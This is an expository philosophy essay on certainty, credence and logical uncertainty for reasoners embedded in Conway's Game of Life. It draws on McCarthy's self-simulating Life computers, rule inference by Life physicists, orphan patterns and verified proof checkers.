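# Probability and certainty for reasoners inside deterministic worlds

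## What it means to reason from inside a determined world

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970, is a cellular automaton, an unbounded grid of square cells, each live or dead, that all update at once by the same fixed, local rule. Philosophers use it as a miniature world because nothing in it happens by chance, yet it can contain machines. People have built working computers in it. Nicolas Loizeau designed one in 2016 that, according to LifeWiki's *8-bit programmable computer*, has about 1.57 million live cells, spread over a region a little more than 300,000 cells on each side, and thirteen instructions, including "print". His improved 2021 version has a display of 32 by 32 pixels.

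Suppose someone programs a larger machine of this sort to search for proofs in arithmetic. After billions of ticks, the word "proved" lights up on its display. The board's starting state determined that those pixels would light at that tick. What can the machine now be sure of? If the result is a theorem, it could not have been false. But the machine and the word on its display are both patterns on the grid, made of the same cells as everything around them.

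This question assumes that some state of such a machine can function as a belief. Readers who doubt that can consider a living creature instead, since Conway thought intelligent, self-reproducing animals would probably emerge on a large enough random Life board, given enough time. The computer scientist John McCarthy imagined a Life physicist, a computer made of Life cells that studies its own world from within.

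### The rule and what it fixes

A deterministic world is one whose complete state at one time, together with its laws, fixes its state at every later time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, "fixes" means logical entailment, in a sense broad enough to include mathematics, so the later states follow from the earlier state and the laws as a conclusion follows from premises. In Life, let s₀ be the initial board and F the function that applies the rule once, giving exactly one next board for each board. Then s₁ = F(s₀), s₂ = F(F(s₀)), and the board at tick t is F applied t times to s₀.

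The rule F determines each cell's next state from its current state and the states of its eight neighbours, the cells that touch it at a side or a corner. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Three live cells sit side by side in a row on an otherwise empty board. The middle one has two live neighbours, so it stays live. Each end cell has only one, so it dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle one each touch all three live cells, so they become live. Every other dead cell touches at most two live cells and stays dead, because a birth takes exactly three. The row has become a column. The next tick turns the column back into the row, and Life enthusiasts call the pattern a blinker.

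Other small patterns move, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four ticks, shifted one cell diagonally. A stream of gliders can therefore carry a signal, and collisions between streams can act as logic gates. Conway used such parts to prove in 1982 that Life contains a universal computer, one that can compute whatever any computer program can. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* describes later constructions, up to a 32-bit processor from December 2024. Nicholas Carlini (2021), in *A Simple CPU on the Game of Life*, built a small processor that factors 15. He notes that its clock never drifts, unlike the clocks in physical hardware, so he could use the exact length of a wire to time an operation.

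Determinism of this kind does not make a world predictable. Because Life can run any program, the limit that Alan Turing found for programs also applies to Life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* concludes that no general algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Some patterns may allow shortcuts, as the blinker does, but in general the way to find out is to run the board and watch.

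Prediction also requires knowing the states of many cells. Influence in Life spreads by at most one cell per tick, so the state of a cell 100 ticks from now can depend on any cell in a square 201 cells wide, which contains 40,401 cells. Someone who knows the states of all but one of them may still predict incorrectly.

In many physical theories the present fixes the past as well as the future, but in Life it fixes only the future. A board with a single live cell and a board with none both lead to the empty board, so nobody can tell from the empty board which came before. Edward Moore and John Myhill proved a theorem, which *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (2022) applies to Life, that a cellular automaton in which distinct finite patterns lead to the same result must also have boards that no earlier board leads to. Finding out whether a given board is one of these can be far harder than computing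 its next step. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) proves that no algorithm can decide this for every board that repeats a finite block forever. For the proof-searching machine, even a complete map of the present board might leave open how the word came to be on the display.

### Predictors outside and inside

The classic picture of a determined world includes a spectator. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and can analyse all of it. To this intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. In the Game of Life, the demon would see the whole board, apply F as often as it liked between two ticks, and never disturb a cell.

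An embedded reasoner, one that is part of the world it reasons about, has none of these advantages. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a paper about how to design AI systems, illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the entire game in his head, so he can be uncertain only about which game he is playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to understand. She is smaller than it, is made of the same material, and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of all of it.

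A finite board of N cells has 2ᴺ possible states. A computer that occupies m of those cells has at most 2ᵐ states, so if m is less than N, it cannot have a different internal state for every state of the board, and it cannot tell some boards apart. It can still hold a full description of the board it lives on if that board is orderly enough to be described briefly, for example if it contains a few machines and a great deal of empty space. But unlike the demon, no embedded reasoner can hold a full description of every possible board.

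An embedded reasoner is limited not only by its size but also by having to learn through physical processes. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, studied this limit in a simple world of classical particles whose positions and momenta change according to deterministic laws. An observer in this world is also a collection of particles, whose positions record what it has learned, and it can learn about an object only by interacting with it. They proved that such an observer can learn two quantities together only if the two pass a mathematical test of compatibility, which the position and momentum of the same particle fail. The object therefore has a complete state that determines its future, but no observer in that world can know that state.

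In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) let the observer's whole physical state count as its record, instead of only half of it. Even then, an observer with only partial information about the state in which the measurement starts can learn at most half of the object's variables. They also found that predicting an object is more severely limited than working out its past.

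The "half" comes from the laws of that toy world and gives no figure for Life, whose laws are quite different. A more general point by Gonda and colleagues does apply to Life. To infer anything from a record, its owner also needs to know what interaction produced it and what states the process could have started from. The word "proved" is such a record. It is evidence of a proof only to a reasoner that knows something about the circuits behind the display, because a stray glider might light the same pixels.

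### Three things called certainty

The number 8,051 is not prime, because 83 × 97 = 8,051, and no arrangement of cells could change that. One thing people mean when they call this claim certain is that it is necessarily true. It would be necessarily true even if nobody believed it or had ever thought of it.

Someone might also be certain of it, in the sense of having credence one. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so credence one is full belief. A person can come to full belief through good or bad reasoning, and people have fully believed many falsehoods.

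In the last sense, certainty comes from an infallible method. For example, we can test whether 8,051 is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 to 89 and looking for a remainder of zero. We can stop at 89 because 90 × 90 is more than 8,051. If the divisions are done correctly, the answer cannot be wrong.

The first sense is different from determinism. In a determined world, everything that happens had to happen given the initial board, but the board could have been different. It is therefore a contingent fact that a particular cell is live at tick 1,000. It is necessarily true that if the board starts this way and follows the rule, that cell is live at tick 1,000.

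Infallible certainty needs a careful definition, because even a lucky guess can be a verdict that could not have been false. Suppose a machine classifies numbers by counting the live cells in an irrelevant corner of the board, printing "composite" if the count is even and "prime" otherwise. Asked about 8,051, it gets an even count and prints "composite". That verdict could not have been false, because 8,051 could not have been prime. If that were enough for infallibility, this guess would qualify, and so would every correct guess at a theorem. Determinism adds a second way to make the same mistake. Given the initial board, the count had to be even, so the machine could not have printed anything else. Neither fact makes its method a reliable test for primes.

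Changing the question exposes the guess. If we ask about 8,053 with the same corner in the same state, the guessing machine prints "composite" again, but 8,053 is prime. The machine that divides gets both numbers right. Infallibility therefore has to be a property of the method across its questions. An infallible method is a procedure that cannot return a false verdict on any question it answers, though it may leave many unanswered. This "cannot" has to cover other questions and other starting boards, because even the guesser could not have failed on the actual board with the actual question.

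A device that only prints "composite" in reply to "8,051" is an awkward case for this definition, because it never returns a false verdict, yet its one answer may also have come from a guess. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Any single judgement falls under many methods, some narrow and some broad, and the verdict on the method depends on which one we pick. The natural reply is to ask how the answer got into the device. The method was division followed by storage if someone divided and stored the result, but it was a coin toss if someone tossed a coin to choose the answer, a fact the narrow description hides. This reply seems right, although deciding where a method begins still takes some judgement.

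### What the probability axioms demand

Philosophers disagree about what probability is, but anyone who treats credences as probabilities is committed to the same three axioms. No claim has a probability below 0. A claim that holds in every possibility has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

A logical truth holds in every possibility, so by the second axiom it has probability 1, however long its proof is. "This cell is live or it is not" has probability 1, and so does a theorem whose shortest proof would cover a million boards.

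The axioms also imply that if a premise is certain, so is anything it entails. Suppose A entails B. Then B is true whenever A is true, and it may also be true when A is false. These cases are mutually exclusive, so by the third axiom P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least P(A). If P(A) is 1, then P(B) is also 1.

Now let A state the Life rule and the complete initial board, and let B state that a certain cell is live at tick 1,000,000. If B is true, A entails it, so a reasoner with credence one in A must also have credence one in B. The same holds for every other truth about every later tick, whether or not the reasoner has computed it. Credence 0.5 in B breaks the axioms, even though it seems sensible for a machine that has not yet run the calculation. The axioms therefore require logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical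 truth and of everything that follows from what one believes.

Defenders reply that the axioms set an ideal, as the demand for consistency does, rather than describe how thinkers behave. The reply has some force against the complaint that people are forgetful or slow, but less in Life, where speed is not the obstacle. A computer that gave credence one to every true claim of the form "this pattern eventually dies out", and credence zero to every false one, would have solved the problem that no algorithm can solve. So no machine on the board can reach the ideal, however large it is or long it runs, and the ideal doesn't specify which credence a machine should hold halfway through a calculation. Demski and Garrabrant listed combining logic with probability among the major open problems for embedded reasoners.

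### Three kinds of uncertainty

Fankhauser and colleagues list many reasons why an agent might be unable to know something, from imprecise instruments to computational difficulty. Only one of them, causal indeterminism, requires that the laws leave anything undetermined. Chaos, which often appears on such lists, magnifies small errors in the description of the starting state. A description of a Life board can't have small errors in that sense, because each cell is either live or dead, and the description can be exactly right. An embedded reasoner can fail to know three kinds of things about such a world.

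Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about which world one is in. A computer in Conway's Game of Life may not know whether a glider is heading towards it from beyond the region its detectors have explored. More observation would tell it.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that logic or computation already settles. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells that defeated Conway's early attempts to follow it to the end, settles down after 1,103 ticks with 116 live cells. A reasoner that knows the rule and the five starting cells has all the facts it needs to work out that number, but before doing the calculation it may reasonably be unsure whether the number is odd or even. It can resolve this doubt only by calculating, not by examining the cells more closely. Yet under the probability axioms, the reasoner can be uncertain about the glider but must be certain about the 116.

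Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when in the world one is, and it can remain even when the whole world is known. Suppose two identical computers sit far apart on one board, with matching surroundings out to the distance from which any signal has yet reached them, and a glider is going to hit only the left-hand one. If each computer has a complete description of the board, each knows that the glider will hit the left-hand computer, but not whether it is that computer. Studying the description can't help, because it includes both computers and doesn't show which one is reading it. The uncertainty can also be about time. A machine that repeats the same cycle of states is in exactly the same state on its third round as on its thousandth, so nothing inside it indicates which round it is on.

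## A Game of Life computer that knows the laws of its world

In a short memo, *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975), John McCarthy described a computer built of Life cells whose program simulates Life, so it has the laws of its own world in memory. It is also given that world's initial state, in a strip of cells listing every cell outside the strip that was live at tick 0. With the laws and the list, McCarthy wrote, the computer can answer any question about the state of the world at a definite time.

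### A list that covers its own cells

Restricting the list to cells outside the strip avoids an infinite regress. Suppose the list also had to include the strip's own live cells, and that writing down the position of one cell took ten live cells. A strip with n live cells would then need n entries, but those entries would contain 10n live cells, each needing its own entry, so no finite list could be complete.

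McCarthy's computer leaves these cells off the list and calculates their states instead. It knows the code, meaning which arrangement of cells stands for which entry, so it can read the list twice. It first reads the entries as information about the rest of the board, then treats them as physical objects and works out which of their cells are live. For example, if every entry occupies 1,000 cells, then cell number 2,345,678 of the strip is the 678th cell of entry 2,346, and the code determines whether that cell is live. The two readings together give the complete board at tick 0. The computer's processor lies outside the strip, so its cells are on the list like all the others there.

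This works only if the list is finite, so the rest of the board must contain finitely many live cells or be regular enough for a finite description. The computer must also keep a copy of the original list, since the simulation starts from tick 0 and the original strip is part of the board at tick 0.

### Why the simulation runs late

To simulate one tick, the computer has to look up cells, count their neighbours and write down the results, and each of these operations takes many ticks of real time. If simulating one tick takes at least s ticks, then at tick t the simulation has reached tick t/s at best. If s is a million, the machine at tick one billion has worked out the board up to tick 1,000 at best. The gap, at least t − t/s ticks, grows for as long as the machine runs.

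It is optimistic to assume that s is constant. The machine's memory contains a picture of an earlier board, and a cell-by-cell picture in a code like this takes up more cells than it depicts. The memory therefore has to grow as the simulation advances, and each simulated tick takes longer when there is more on the board.

A Game of Life computer can predict some facts about its own future without simulating every tick. McCarthy's conclusion that it can never predict its own future holds for a machine that only simulates tick by tick. But a machine with a clock as regular as the one in Carlini's processor, which pulses every 60 ticks, can work out with one division that a pulse is due at tick 60 billion, provided it can also show that nothing will hit the clock before then. No such shortcut can cover everything the machine will do, because someone could wire it to do the opposite of whatever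 it predicted.

The delay also affects the machine's knowledge of the past. At tick one billion, it has derived every detail of the first thousand ticks but nothing about the 999,999,000 that followed. Anything it knows about those later ticks comes from records or shortcuts.

McCarthy then imagined several such computers on one board, each knowing the rule and the entire initial configuration, with goals that require them to communicate, cooperate and compete. He thought it evident that to act effectively they would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another, even though each could "in principle" predict the others from the starting state. The slowdown makes this plausible, because a machine would finish simulating another's next move long after the other had made it. Predicting the move from a rough theory of the other's goals is far quicker, but the theory can be wrong, so these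 machines would need something like probabilities to deal with each other, even though they could derive every step of their world.

### Can a part simulate the whole?

People often claim that no part of a world could perfectly simulate the whole. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that logic alone rules out an exact simulation of the universe from within. The simulation would have to include the computer that runs it, and that simulated computer would have to run the simulation too, and so on without end. The paper adds that no simulation from within could run faster than the universe itself.

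McCarthy's machine simulates the world that contains it without an infinite regress, because each picture shows an earlier time. If s is a million, the machine's memory at tick one trillion holds a picture of the board at tick one million. In that picture, the machine's memory holds a picture of tick 1. The nesting stops there because the machine had not yet simulated anything at tick 1. Longer runs add more layers, but the number of layers is finite at any tick.

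In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) proved that a universe can contain a computer that calculates the state of that whole universe, computer included, at any chosen later time. The result holds for any universe whose evolution a program can calculate and which can contain a computer able to run any program. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that some programs can work with their own complete text. Wolpert's definition of simulation allows the calculation to take as long as it needs. His model gives the computer an expandable memory and a finite environment, which fits a Life board with finitely many live cells reasonably well.

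Wolpert also discusses an argument that self-simulation must be contradictory, because a computer that simulated itself and everything else would seem to have to be more powerful than itself. He compares this to an old argument that no machine could copy itself without being destroyed in the process. John von Neumann refuted that argument by designing a machine in a cellular automaton that copies itself and survives.

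A narrower version of the claim holds, because an embedded reasoner is smaller than its world. The machine can't store a cell-by-cell record of the whole board's current state. On a finite board, its memory can't keep expanding, so the simulation also runs out of space eventually, unless the board stays orderly enough for a compressed description.

McCarthy's machine lacks time, but its simulation is exact. So one argument that a determined world must look partly random from the inside fails here, because it assumes that any simulation must leave something out and that the omitted part will show up as noise.

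### What happens to probability

Under the probability axioms, a reasoner with credence one in the rule and the initial board must have credence one or zero in every claim about whether a cell is live at a given tick, such as "this cell is live at tick 5,000". The same is true of claims built from these, such as how many gliders are on the board at that tick.

Evidence no longer changes these credences, so a logically omniscient machine would learn nothing about the history of its world by looking at it. The probability of B given evidence E is P(B and E) divided by P(E). When P(B) is 1, P(B and E) equals P(E) and the result is 1 whatever E is, and when P(B) is 0, P(B and E) is 0 and so is the result.

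Self-locating uncertainty is the only kind the omniscient machine can have. It can search the complete history for every place and tick at which a machine has exactly its current memory contents. If it finds one, it knows its own position and the time. If it finds two, it can't tell which of them it is, just like the twin computers waiting for the glider.

McCarthy's machine can't carry out that search because its present lies far beyond the point its simulation has reached, so it has to rely on a counter for the time. It also has logical uncertainty about nearly everything. When the simulation stands at tick 1,000, the machine may have no idea whether a certain cell is live at tick 2,000. Logical inductors, which are computable processes that assign changing probabilities to logical sentences, are one method for choosing a credence between 0 and 1 in such cases. The doubt is temporary, because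 if s stays at a million, the simulation will reach tick 2,000 when the world is at tick two billion.

### Questions without a date

The question "Will this pattern ever die out?" has no time limit, so simulation can settle it only if the answer is yes. A pattern that dies out does so at some particular tick, which the simulation will eventually reach. But live cells after a trillion ticks don't rule out that the pattern will die later. Sometimes a proof can show that it never will. For example, a blinker returns to its original state after two ticks, so it will go on for ever.

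Turing's limit rules out an algorithm that answers the question for every pattern, but by itself it doesn't show that there is a pattern McCarthy's machine can't settle. To show that, suppose the machine uses a proof system that never proves anything false. If the system contained a proof for every pattern that lives for ever, the machine could settle every case by alternating between running the pattern and searching for a proof, since one of the two would eventually succeed. No algorithm can do this, so at least one pattern lives for ever without the system containing a proof that it does. A stronger system might prove it for that pattern, but would miss another.

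The rule and the starting board determine whether this pattern survives, just as they determine the board at tick 5,000, and the axioms of probability require credence one that it does. The machine may grow more confident as the ticks pass, but it will never establish that the pattern survives, either by simulation or by a proof in its system.

*Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) points out that the question becomes decidable on a finite board, because the board has only finitely many states. A board of 20 by 20 cells whose edges join up has 2⁴⁰⁰ states, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. A pattern still alive after that many ticks must have repeated a state, so it will never die. Someone watching from outside could use this method given enough time, but a machine on the board couldn't, because counting up to 2⁴⁰⁰ would need a counter of 400 cells, which is the entire board.

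### A physicist who has to find the rule

All of this assumes that the machine's information is correct. If the list omits a single live cell, the machine may end up certain of falsehoods about every later tick. It can check for errors by comparing its simulation of a past tick with a record made at that tick. A mismatch would show that the list, the rule, the record or the machine is faulty. A match would be some evidence that all four are sound, but it wouldn't prove it.

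In a later memo, *Gedanken Experiments with Life World Physicists* (1983), McCarthy imagined physicists in a Life world who have to discover, rather than being told, that its fundamental physics is the Life automaton. He wanted to know what structures and programs would allow them to do it. Without some contact with their surroundings or some information in advance, they could never find out anything about their world. A computer can run any program, so it might be simulating a completely different world while knowing nothing of its own.

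A physicist can act on its surroundings fairly easily by firing gliders from a gun it controls. Sensing the surroundings is harder, because a glider fired at an object to identify it usually changes or destroys the object. McCarthy compared Life to a world where people can transmit information only with machine guns. Random surroundings would also probably destroy the physicist.

McCarthy considered giving the physicist a shield, an active pattern that constantly reports its own condition and can advance into the disorder outside. If no shield could last, the physicist might retreat, building new shield faster than the disorder broke through the old one, as long as it had open space behind it. It was also possible that nothing protects against random surroundings and that physicists can live only in regular worlds. McCarthy did not find this too discouraging, because humans can't survive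 in the centre of a star either. But he worried that if the conditions for survival were too strict, the physics might stay hidden.

Nobody has settled which of these is true. In the comments on Flint (2021), *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Oscar Cunningham described firing gliders along twenty adjacent lanes into ash, the small still and oscillating patterns that a random region settles into. He had hoped that each collision would remove more ash than it made. Another commenter had tried the same with glider guns and reported a "stalagmite of ash". Dave Greene later added that newer experiments made a workable space-cleaning mechanism look much more likely, although not yet proven.

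### Narrowing down 262,144 rules

Suppose a physicist has survived and can make reliable observations. It assumes that a cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are live. There are two possible states and nine possible counts, from zero to eight, so such a rule is a table of 18 entries, each either "live next" or "dead next". That makes 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules. The physicist starts with equal credence in every rule, so its credence in Life is 1/262,144.

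Each time the physicist sees an entry of the table for the first time, half of the remaining rules drop out and its credence in Life doubles. One tick of a blinker fills in the six entries for dead cells with zero, one, two or three live neighbours and live cells with one or two, which leaves 2¹² rules. The physicist then needs to see different patterns to rule out any more, because the blinker repeats the same six entries every tick.

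| Pattern observed for one tick | New entries | Rules left | Credence in Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 262,144 | 1/262,144 |
| Blinker | 6 | 4,096 | 1/4,096 |
| Solid square, 3 by 3 | 3 | 512 | 1/512 |
| Same square with a dead centre | 2 | 128 | 1/128 |

Seven entries are still missing at this point, most of them for crowded neighbourhoods, such as a live cell with seven live neighbours. This makes McCarthy's worry about hidden physics concrete, because in a world calm enough for a physicist to survive, some of these arrangements may never occur unless the physicist makes them.

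The physicist's own body can supply some of the evidence. If it knows which cells it consists of, it can rule out many tables because its parts keep working. For example, if dead cells with no live neighbours came to life, the empty space in its circuits would fill at once. This doesn't contradict McCarthy's point about the isolated computer, because knowledge of one's own construction is already information about the world.

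When the physicist has seen all 18 entries, only Life remains, and it has credence one. No later observation could lower that credence, provided the assumption about the kind of rule holds. If the physicist allows the next state to depend on which neighbours are live, not just how many, the table has 512 entries and there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible rules. Certainty would then take 512 different observations, and the 18 that looked conclusive would still leave an enormous number of candidates.

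No number of observations made today can rule out every rival. For example, the world might follow Life until tick one trillion and something else afterwards. This hypothesis fits everything anyone can observe before then exactly as well as permanent Life does, so the evidence doesn't change the ratio of the physicist's credences in the two. If the physicist begins with nine times as much credence in permanent Life as in this rival, it will still have nine times as much at tick 999,999,999,999. Such a world wouldn't be a cellular automaton, since a cellular automaton has one fixed rule. But the physicist can't rule out the rival on those grounds unless it already knows that it lives in a cellular automaton, which is part of what it was trying to find out.

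### When belief in a law approaches one

The physicist can do better if it considers every possible switching time together. Suppose it gives credence 1/2 to Life for ever and divides the other half among the hypotheses that the rule changes at tick 1, at tick 2 and so on, with tick n getting 1/(n(n + 1)) of that half. These shares add up to 1. Each tick without a change refutes one of these hypotheses. After T such ticks, the remaining ones are those that started with 1/(T + 1) of that half between them, so the credence in permanent Life rises to (T + 1)/(T + 2). This is 0.99 after 98 ticks and 0.999 after 998, and it approaches 1 without ever reaching it.

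Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, worked out when this happens in general. They assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language rich enough for ordinary mathematics. Let L be a universal law, here that the board follows the Life rule at every tick, and let Eₙ be the statement that it has done so for the first n ticks. Since L entails Eₙ, the probability of L given Eₙ is P(L)/P(Eₙ). This ratio approaches 1 if and only if the law's initial probability, P(L), is above zero and P(Eₙ) converges to P(L) as n grows.

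The requirement about P(Eₙ) can fail. If P(L) is 0.5 and P(Eₙ) levels off at 0.6, then belief in the law never rises above 5/6. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that the law fails at some tick even though it holds at tick 1, tick 2 and every other tick that one can name. Formal logic alone doesn't exclude this possibility. A probability assignment that gives such possibilities probability 0 for all universal claims satisfies what Hutter and colleagues call the Gaifman condition, after the logician Haim Gaifman.

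Their other general condition is named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. The condition requires a probability above zero for every sentence that could be true in a world where any two different functions give different values for some object the language can name. Hutter and colleagues proved that an assignment can confirm every universal law that could be true in such a world if and only if it satisfies both conditions. Such assignments exist. Confirmation here means only that belief approaches 1 as the number of instances grows, and the theorem does not establish how quickly this happens.

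They also use the old philosophical example of black ravens to show how an innocent-looking probability assignment can prevent learning from experience. Somebody who treats the colour of each raven as an independent coin toss gives probability 1/2 to the next one being black, however many black ravens they have already seen. Such a person is also certain from the outset that a raven of another colour exists. A Life physicist who treated ticks this way would still give the rule an even chance of holding at the next tick after seeing it hold a trillion times.

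The physicist with the 18-entry table started from the same kind of assignment, since giving all the tables equal credence makes each entry an independent coin toss. After seeing 17 entries that agree with Life, it still gives probability 1/2 to the last one agreeing. It can become certain only because the table is finite and it can observe every entry.

Hutter and colleagues prove that good probability assignments exist, but their construction requires operations that no computer can perform, so no machine on the board could follow it exactly. They left open the search for workable approximations. Their probabilities also give every logically valid sentence probability 1, so they describe a reasoner that is uncertain about the law of its world but never about logic.

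### Patterns that show the world is young

A physicist who does know the rule can sometimes learn the age of its world from a single pattern. Patterns with no possible predecessor, called orphans, can occur only on the starting board. In 1972 Conway offered $50 to anyone who could settle whether a configuration can have a parent but no grandparent. A member of the ConwayLife forum with the username mtve found one in 2016. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, then proved that for every number n there is a finite pattern that can appear after n ticks but never later.

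Salo and Törmä's construction starts from a background they named köynnös, Finnish for "vine", which is a 6-by-3 block of cells repeated in all directions. Every live cell has three live neighbours and every dead cell has four live neighbours, so nothing ever changes. A computer search showed that this background also has no predecessor except itself. Salo and Törmä change one cell, run the rule for n ticks and cut out a large patch around the disturbance. A disturbance in köynnös can't die away, and it spreads left and right by one column per tick. Going backwards, it must narrow by one column on each side per tick, so n ticks back it is one column wide. One tick earlier there would be no disturbance, but undisturbed köynnös only produces undisturbed köynnös. The patch therefore has no ancestor n + 1 ticks back.

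For n = 28, the recipe gives a patch of 397 by 503 cells. If this patch is on the board, the world is at most 28 ticks old. This follows deductively, provided the rule has held since the beginning. A physicist who is only 99 per cent sure of the rule can't be completely sure of this limit. If someone interfered with the board from outside, the pattern would show only how recently they did so.

Information travels at most one cell per tick, so nothing from the patch's centre can reach an observer outside it in fewer than about 200 ticks. By then, patterns of this kind have long been impossible, and the observer would have to infer from later traces that the patch had once existed. Other patterns can appear much later. Salo and Törmä proved that there are square patterns whose last possible date grows exponentially with the number of cells in them, so a fairly small one could still appear after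 far more ticks than an observer would need to inspect it.

The physicist would also have to recognise the pattern as an orphan. A predecessor proves that a pattern isn't an orphan, and anyone can check it by running the rule once. But Salo and Törmä showed in their later work on predecessors that recognising orphans is coNP-complete, so if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, some orphans have no comparably short proof that they are orphans. A physicist could therefore know the rule, have a complete and accurate record of an orphan, and still be unsure whether it had found evidence of a young world.

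Two patterns together can also limit the age of a world when neither does alone. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) constructed a finite pattern that can occur at arbitrarily late times, as can the same pattern after a quarter turn. But no board containing both, at any distance apart, can occur arbitrarily late. The first pattern requires earlier boards to have contained a vertical lane of cells in particular states, and the turned pattern requires a horizontal one. Both lanes get longer the further back one goes, so far enough back they would have to cross, and the same cell would need to be in two different states. The proof relies on computer checks of two local steps. Gan and colleagues also proved a version for boards of finite age, in which the range of excluded distances grows in proportion to the board's age. A physicist who found both patterns on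 one board could therefore use the distance between them to calculate a maximum age for the world.

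## A proof checked by a machine made of cells

A Life physicist can never rule out that the law of its world will change tomorrow. Arithmetic seems safer, since no change in the law could make 8,051 prime. A computer on a Life board can check proofs. It receives a list of formulas and checks that each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. It can do this without insight, by comparing strings of symbols. If every formula passes, the computer displays "proved" and stores the last one in memory as a theorem.

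We assume that the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, so anything with a valid proof is true. (A reasoner faces separate difficulties in trying to prove this about its own system.) Under this assumption, can the machine be logically certain of the theorem?

### A circuit with a proof of correctness

A machine made of Life cells can't wear out, because every cell always follows the rule, so people can prove theorems about what the machine will do. Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, did this for a circuit of Life cells that simulates Life. A square block of 3,150 by 3,150 cells represents a single cell. Copies of the block fill the plane and exchange signals with their neighbours, and simulating one tick takes 35,160 real ticks. They proved that, for every starting pattern and every number of simulated ticks, reading one particular cell in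 each block at the right moment gives exactly the board that Life would have produced.

The proof reaches a conclusion about all future time in a finite number of steps. It simulates each logic gate for 60 ticks with symbols in place of signals, each symbol standing for either a signal or no signal. It then shows that the gate has returned to its original state, except that every symbol has moved one place along. A gate that does this once will do it for ever, whatever signals come in. The proof also goes through all 512 arrangements of a cell and its neighbours to confirm that the block's logic agrees with the Life rule. HOL4, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only when it can derive it by basic logical rules, checked the result.

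A real proof checker would probably share its board with other things. Myreen and Carneiro define a pattern's area of influence as every cell at most one step from a live cell of the pattern. If the areas of two patterns don't overlap, each pattern goes through the next tick as if the other weren't there. Their final theorem needs no condition about gliders from outside, because the blocks fill the plane. A smaller machine does need a condition on its surroundings. Its display is safe until tick one billion if every cell within a billion cells of it starts as the designers intended, since nothing from further away can arrive by then.

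Myreen and Carneiro verified a simulator, but nobody seems to have verified a proof checker made of Life cells. Life can run any program, though, and verified proof checkers exist on conventional computers. In 2022 Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues proved that Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, produces only valid theorems, and their proof extends down to the machine code.

### The case for certainty

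Let C be the claim that the board follows the Life rule and that the machine and its surroundings started as the designers intended. If the design has been proved correct, C entails that the display shows "proved" only for formulas with valid proofs. This guarantee depends on Life being deterministic. If cells could occasionally flip by chance, even a perfect design would only be very reliable. The guarantee covers every question the checker could answer and every starting board on which C is true, so the checker's method is infallible in the full sense.

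A separate argument starts from the probability axioms, which require credence one in every theorem. A glider that wrecks the display doesn't make it possible for the theorem to be false. So news about the machine's condition has no bearing on the theorem, and a reasoner that lowered its credence because of a faulty circuit would move away from the only credence the axioms allow.

This is correct about the ideal, but the machine needs a policy for responding to the word "proved", and only a reasoner that already knows which formulas are theorems can get one from the ideal.

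In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. A child can know there is a cup on the table without knowing how eyesight works. On a reliabilist view of knowledge, a sound and undisturbed checker knows its theorem even if it has never examined its own wiring. Requiring that examination first would be unreasonable, because the circuit doing the examining would need to be examined too.

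That seems a good reason to say that the machine can know theorems, but a weaker reason for it to give them credence one. Two machines could have identical memories even though one checked the proof and a stray glider wrote the result into the other. On the reliabilist view, only the first machine knows the theorem, but both respond identically to every question about it. If each machine gave credence one to whatever its memory lists as proved, the second would be certain of something that might be false. The first machine also couldn't establish its reliability by counting its true verdicts if its only evidence that they were true was that it had printed them.

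### The case against

C is a claim about which cells were live, and no proof in arithmetic can establish it. The machine's memory might contain the theorem because the machine checked a proof, or because something hit the memory. Or the board might have started with the machine already in this state, with a record of a check that never happened. How seriously to take this last possibility depends on how common false memories are, which is a question about whole boards. But if the machine gives any credence to a history in which a falsehood could have ended up on the list, it can't have credence one in everything on the list.

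The machine could run the check again, scan its circuits, or surround itself with the self-reporting shield that McCarthy imagined for his physicists. Each leaves another pattern in memory, which might have got there in any of the same ways.

Suppose the machine has stored a million theorems and gives each of them credence one. By the probability axioms, it must also have credence one that all of them are true. But suppose it also thinks that each entry has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being a mistake. Then it should have about 63 per cent credence that the list contains at least one mistake, which is inconsistent with having credence one that every theorem is true.

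David Hume made this argument about people in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are infallible, but that we apply them with fallible faculties. He regarded reason as "a kind of cause, of which truth is the natural effect", and because other causes can interfere with it, he concluded that all knowledge "degenerates into probability". As evidence, he observed that a mathematician's confidence in a proof grows each time he runs over it, and grows further when his friends approve it, which could not happen if the first reading had made him certain.

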